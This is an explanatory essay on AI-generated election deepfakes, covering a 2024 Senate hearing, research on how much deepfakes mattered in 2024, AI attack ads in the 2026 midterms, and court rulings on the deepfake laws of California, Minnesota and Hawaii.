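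Feiner's story *Censorship accusations loom over Big Tech hearing on election threats* (2024) focused instead on Republicans' years of accusations that platforms suppressed conservative speech at the government's request. That June, the Supreme Court had rejected a case on the subject, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The ruling allowed officials to resume talking to the companies about election threats, but the accusations still affected what the witnesses were willing to promise. Marco Rubio, the committee's senior Republican, warned that removing foreign accounts that amplify a view can stigmatise Americans who sincerely hold it. Clegg told him that Meta had "learned our lesson" from the pandemic and must act independently when governments apply pressure.

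Feiner's quotations match the transcript in substance, and she was right that censorship shaped the hearing, but her story left out the counterfeit news sites that took up much of it. Warner and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, displayed Russian copies of Fox News and Washington Post pages with real reporters' bylines and invented headlines. Only the web address showed that they were fake. Rubio did not object to removing these pages, which he called "just purely fake". The two parties therefore disagreed less than Feiner's headline suggests. Their dispute was mainly about foreign amplification of opinions that Americans already held, and about how far platforms should police domestic speech.

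Democrat Jon Ossoff asked what the companies would do, just before an election, about a deepfake of a candidate that was provably fake but could not be traced to a foreign government. Of the questions asked, this was the closest to the Biden robocall. Clegg said Meta would label the deepfake and could show it to fewer people. Walker said Google would alert the government's foreign influence task force. Labelling depends on someone spotting the fake, and Clegg conceded that Russian networks would not add the invisible watermarks that help platforms identify AI content.

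Tom Cotton, a Republican, doubted that much of this mattered. He asked whether AI memes of Donald Trump rescuing ducks and geese were dangerous, and Smith agreed that he wasn't worried about them. When Clegg distinguished playful uses of AI from dangerous ones, Cotton asked who would decide which was which. None of the witnesses gave a full answer, and campaigns soon made ads that were hard to classify as either.

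### What turned up in 2024

The last-minute deepfake that Smith feared did not decide the election. Michigan Public (2024) reported in December that the wave of targeted deepfakes "didn't really materialize", and the most visible AI content in many countries was memes that nobody tried to pass off as real. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI had not driven the two big falsehoods of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. Another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had still been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

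For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of known AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and, if it was, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. These included parodies, chatbots that got election facts wrong, and a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams, so only 35 of the 74 political cases were deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that any of the 39 deceptive items could have been replicated for a few hundred dollars at most by hiring an image editor, a video editor or a voice actor. One video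 in the database used a hired stage actor, not AI. The essay also cited a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing such as slowing down a speech, were seven times as common as AI content.

This is good evidence that deception didn't depend on AI in 2024, but weaker evidence of how much deception there was. WIRED could list only the cases that came to light, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began collecting in September 2023, had 133 entries. A cloned voice calling a county election office, as in the Arizona exercise, would appear in such a list only if someone recognised and reported it. The cost estimates also cover each fake separately, although AI saves far more for someone who wants fifty versions the same day.

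Such a collection also can't show what voters believed. It gives a video that millions watched the same weight as one that hardly anyone saw, and it records what the maker intended, which may differ from what viewers took away. Measuring belief would require surveys or experiments with people who had seen the fakes and people who hadn't. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false stories mostly reach partisans who already agree with them, so a larger supply changes few minds. That is plausible, but they did not test it with the 78 cases. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly describes strong direct effects on voters as unlikely, but allows that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates. Voters in local races often have little other information.

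### The Schumer video

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. By June 2026, PolitiFact saw signs that this caution was fading. It quoted Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had made the practice seem normal.

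The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, had already gone further. On 17 October 2025, during a government shutdown, it posted a 30-second ad on X and YouTube in which a realistic AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, grinned and repeated, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to the news site Punchbowl, which had published them only as text, so the NRSC invented the footage. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) described the ad's label as a small, transparent watermark in the bottom right-hand corner reading "AI GENERATED". YouTube added its own notice about altered content.

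The NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended the video by saying, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words". On X she told critics to "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose". Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the committee could have printed the quotation over a photograph, as campaigns often do. He also thought people scrolling quickly would miss the label.

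Farid's argument is stronger. Rodriguez's defence covers the words, but the NRSC made up the grin, the tone and the repetition, which give the ad most of its force. The ad also cut the explanation that followed in the interview, where Schumer said Democrats had prepared for health care to become the focus of the dispute. Campaigns have long quoted opponents selectively without AI, but viewers of an ordinary attack ad can see that the politician isn't on screen saying the line, whereas this ad appeared to show Schumer gloating.

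### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Other campaigns adopted the method. In Texas, Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate, released an ad in which an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that a notice about AI appears only at the 20-second mark. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the script drew on Talarico's real remarks about God and gender but changed some of the wording and combined separate remarks. Paxton therefore could not fully rely on the NRSC's defence that the words were genuine.

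Some ads were so fanciful that few attentive viewers would believe them. One from the Texas primaries showed Republican senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for his seat. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people still mistake parody for fact because they scroll past the clues, and that its makers are often happy when viewers take it literally.

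The best running count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals and deepfakes themselves. By May 2026 they had found 33 such ads, with spending of at least $19.7 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By 4 September the total had reached at least 164 ads and just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In mid-October it was 220 ads and at least $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

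After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. The $187 million is less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had estimated for all campaign advertising by late October. The Wesleyan researchers who produced the AI ad figures call them an undercount. The figures also include any ad that AI generated or enhanced, so they do not measure spending on deepfakes.

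The growth suggests that AI has not remained marginal in campaigns, but it doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI had not transformed political deception. Many of the new ads came from known sponsors with large budgets who could have paid actors and editors instead. The change is that major campaigns now put invented footage of their opponents into paid advertising.

### Labels, persuasion and trust

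More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no AI disclaimer, according to a report covered by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share may be higher, since unlabelled AI ads are harder to find. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed the patchwork of state laws.

Viewers may not remember a label even when one appears. Researchers tested two disclaimers based on state requirements. Michigan's said that the video showed speech or conduct that "did not occur", while Florida's said only that generative AI had helped create it. As many as 37% of participants did not recall seeing a disclaimer, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Viewers would probably be no more likely to recall a faint watermark like the one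 on the Schumer video. Because viewers lose trust in candidates who use AI, campaigns also have a reason to omit the label where the law allows.

There is little evidence so far that AI makes ads more persuasive. A study that Greenwood reported in September 2026 in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* found that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people, though liking an ad is different from voting because of it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates about another purpose, based on the cartoonish videos for Spencer Pratt's Los Angeles mayoral campaign. Such videos may mainly excite online influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in money and followers without winning over local voters.

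An ad can also do damage without fooling anyone. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that footage of a public figure doing something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know it is fake. Nate Persily of Stanford worried more that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said constant suspicion is tiring, and that people may come to assume everything is fake until someone proves otherwise. Fontes had hoped to avoid that mistrust, which open, legal campaign ads could spread as readily as the covert attacks his staff rehearsed.

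## State election-deepfake laws and the court challenges

While Congress and the FEC argued over federal rules, most states passed their own, as Fischer had preferred. In May 2024, Klobuchar counted 14 states with labelling laws. By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures figure cited in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Courts had permanently blocked laws in two more states, California and Hawaii.

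Most of the 29 states require a disclaimer on political ads that use AI. California's AB 2355 requires candidates and political action committees to disclose any use of AI to create or substantially alter an ad. Colorado and Utah demand more detail, such as who made the deepfake and when.

A few states ban deepfakes instead. Minnesota and Texas do so for a set period before an election, and Maryland does so all year. California's AB 2655 would have required social media companies to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

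### The Harris video and California's response

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", released a fake campaign ad for Kamala Harris. In it, a clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title and disclosed the digital editing. Elon Musk then shared the video on X without saying it was a parody.

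California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed AB 2355, AB 2655 and AB 2839. Kohls sued over AB 2655 and AB 2839 within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. His suit did not challenge AB 2355.

AB 2839 applied to people who posted deepfakes. It covered election material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and in some cases 60 days after, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. The law allowed parody only with a disclaimer, and Kohls's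 lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos.

AB 2839 took effect at once, but fifteen days later, on 2 October, Judge John Mendez granted a preliminary injunction, which stops a law from being enforced while a case about it continues. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024) accepted that the state had a valid interest in protecting elections, but found the law far too broad. The order left the disclosure rule for candidates and committees in force, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

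### Why AB 2655 fell under Section 230

X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee brought their own challenges, and the court joined them to Kohls's. Mendez decided the challenge to AB 2655 first, without ruling on the constitutional questions.

Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields online platforms from most liability for what users post. It forbids treating a platform as the publisher of someone else's content and overrides conflicting state laws. AB 2655 conflicted with it fairly directly, because a platform that left a deepfake up would have had to answer in court for a user's post.

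Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that nothing in AB 2655 could be saved, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble. But a week later, in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. This agreement allowed Mendez to leave the free speech arguments against AB 2655 undecided. Axios' statement that California's laws were struck down on First Amendment grounds is therefore true only of AB 2839.

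Mendez could not use Section 230 to settle the case against AB 2839 in the same way, because Kohls made his own videos and Section 230 does not protect people from liability for content they create. Mendez instead had to decide whether the Constitution protected the videos.

### AB 2839 under strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law, requires the law to serve a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means. Courts normally apply it when a law singles out speech for its content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dated 29 August 2025, Mendez found that AB 2839 singled out speech for its content because it applied only to false depictions on certain election topics. The law also treated speech differently by viewpoint, punishing deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered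 one, and it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers.

California tried to avoid the test by comparing its law to the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez rejected both comparisons. Defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputations, but AB 2839 punished content that was only likely to do harm and let almost anyone sue. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. California replied that lies meant to manipulate voters cause real harm, but under the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez*, an intent to deceive does not by itself remove constitutional protection.

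The state then had to show a compelling interest, and it did. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing expert evidence that they can confuse voters or keep them from voting. The examples presented to him included the fake Biden robocall.

AB 2839 failed on the means. A state must use the least restrictive way of achieving its aim, and Mendez named several that would restrict less speech:

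- California could rely on existing law, including defamation, privacy and copyright.
- It could ban only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation.
- It could let only candidates who had suffered harm sue.
- It could pay for public education, or leave correction to fact-checkers and to tools such as X's Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts.

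California's expert answered that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert described Community Notes and the chatbot Grok as scalable solutions that people were already using. That is weak evidence, because wide use of a tool does not show that a correction will reach voters in the last two days before an election. But the state had the burden of proof, and Mendez found that it had offered no substantial evidence against the alternatives.

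His suggestions for a narrower law are more persuasive. A ban on lies about voting procedure could have covered the Biden robocall, but it would not have covered Kohls's video or the AI attack ads of 2026. A state that followed his advice would therefore have to leave most campaign deepfakes unregulated.

California also argued that AB 2839 only required a label. Mendez replied that a mandatory disclaimer on parody would "kill the joke", and he treated the requirement as compelled speech. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague, partly because the state's lawyers could not say whether Kohls's video broke it, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Newsom had cited the same video as an example of what the law should stop.

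The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief, on AB 2655, in January 2026. The plaintiffs answered on 11 March, asking the court to keep that law blocked, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. They rely on Section 230 and, as a fallback, on the First Amendment. The court does not appear to have ruled. If the state wins and the Ninth Circuit vacates the judgment, California's promise not to enforce AB 2655 will end. A state win on Section 230 would not revive AB 2839.

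### Minnesota's criminal ban

Minnesota passed its law in May 2023, more than a year before California's. The law makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake in the 90 days before a vote without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The deepfake must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it, and making it must depend substantially on technology, which excludes human impressions.

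The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists penalties of up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, or up to five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases. In 2024 the legislature extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the absentee voting period. A state or local candidate convicted under the law now also forfeits the nomination or office.

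Kohls sued in Minnesota ten days after he sued in California. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, joined the suit. On 10 January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino denied them a preliminary injunction, giving a different reason for each plaintiff.

Kohls lacked standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles someone to sue. Provinzino reasoned that no reasonable person would believe his videos because he labelled them as parody, so they were not deepfakes under the statute and it posed no threat to him. Franson did have standing, since a reasonable person might believe the same video without its label. But she had waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for, and the delay undercut her claim that she needed urgent protection.

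Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, had submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a misinformation expert, on the dangers of deepfakes. It cited an article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), and Judge Provinzino excluded the declaration. The exclusion did not affect the result, because she never decided the question the declaration addressed.

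The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, affirmed her decision in *Kohls v. Ellison* on 9 February 2026. Franson argued that her delay should be measured from the 2024 amendments, but the judges replied that her planned posts had arguably been criminal since 2023. Kohls argued that the law would deter others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of this, and people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. Both plaintiffs wanted guidance on the First Amendment, but the judges declined to give it and left open whether the law is constitutional.

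Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not the video, while the statute's test is only how realistic the material is. The objection has some force, because the same clip was legal when Kohls posted it and arguably criminal when Franson shared it, and a label in a title is easily lost when someone copies a video. Minnesota courts could also read the statute differently, because a federal court's interpretation of state law does not bind them. The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X.

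X sued Ellison in 2025, arguing that the law violates the Constitution and conflicts with Section 230. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explained that the district court let the Section 230 claim proceed but paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had ruled on Kohls's appeal. Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim in December 2025. The Minnesota law punishes only people who intend to affect an election, and X's lawyer had conceded that the company never shares deepfakes with that intent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

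The argument that won in California therefore failed in Minnesota without a ruling on its merits. California's AB 2655 required platforms to act, so X was plainly subject to it. X has since amended its Minnesota complaint, and by late September 2026 Ellison had asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. There is no sign of a ruling yet. In a separate case, Musk's AI company is fighting Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

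### The Hawaii ruling

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 made it an offence to distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. The Act covered only "advertisements", but defined these as almost any communication, paid or not, that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, and an offence intended to cause violence was a felony.

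A deepfake was legal if it carried a disclaimer that met strict requirements. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who altered existing footage also had to say where the original came from.

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, sued in June 2025, eight months before the next enforcement period. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". She refused to add a disclaimer and said she would stay silent rather than risk prosecution. She avoided both problems that had defeated the Minnesota plaintiffs, because her posts would have had no label and she had not waited until an election was close.

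Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the plaintiffs on 30 January 2026, three days before the Act was due to apply again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) was a final judgment. Park found that the Act discriminated by content and speaker and violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. She also called it "unconstitutionally vague", according to Legal Insurrection, a conservative law blog.

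Unlike AB 2839, the Act did not single out deepfakes that hurt a candidate, because flattering ones can change votes too. Its failure was therefore not due to taking sides. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, treats the Act's breadth as its main fault.

### Which features have lasted

| Feature | Law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must remove users' deepfakes | California AB 2655 | Blocked under Section 230, with an appeal pending |
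| Broad ban, with lawsuits by any recipient | California AB 2839 | Blocked under the First Amendment |
| Broad ban, lifted by a prominent disclaimer | Hawaii Act 191 | Blocked under the First and Fourteenth Amendments |
| Criminal ban before an election, with proof of intent | Minnesota | In force, constitutionality undecided |
| AI disclosure by candidates and committees | California AB 2355 | Not challenged in Kohls's case |

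None of these laws has survived a ruling on its merits. Minnesota's is still in force because its challengers acted too late or their facts did not support a challenge. It would probably fail the test that Mendez applied, though his reasoning does not bind judges in Minnesota. It is narrower than AB 2839 because it requires proof of intent and does not let every viewer sue. But it allows jail time for realistic deepfakes of candidates on any subject, not just lies about how to vote.

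Disclosure rules for campaigns have the best prospects because they don't ban any content and they apply to organisations that already have to identify themselves on many of their ads. The California and Hawaii cases were about private citizens and satirists, and a label can ruin their jokes. A campaign that makes a satirical ad could still make the same argument, and no court has yet ruled on that argument from a campaign.

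The Senate's proposed ban on deceptive deepfakes would face the same test. It avoids two of AB 2839's faults by allowing only the candidate to sue and by exempting satire without requiring a label. But it would still restrict many false depictions besides lies about voting procedure.

California and Hawaii have turned to laws that are not limited to elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images, took effect on 3 August 2026. In July, Hawaii passed a law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent, according to Axios.

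### A possible federal override

Congress could also displace state laws that the courts have left in place. Feiner noted in 2026 that a draft bill could override state AI laws for three years. If Congress enacted such an override in 2027, it would last through the 2028 presidential election.

The proposed federal override's effect on election laws would depend on how the final text defined a state AI law. AB 2355 explicitly regulates the use of AI in ads, so a broad definition could include it. Minnesota's statute refers only to "technical means", so the state could argue that it regulates election conduct rather than AI. An override limited to companies that develop AI would probably leave both laws in place, since they apply to people who make or share political material. A broad override would remove most of the disclaimers that state laws now require, unless a federal rule on deepfakes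 replaced them.
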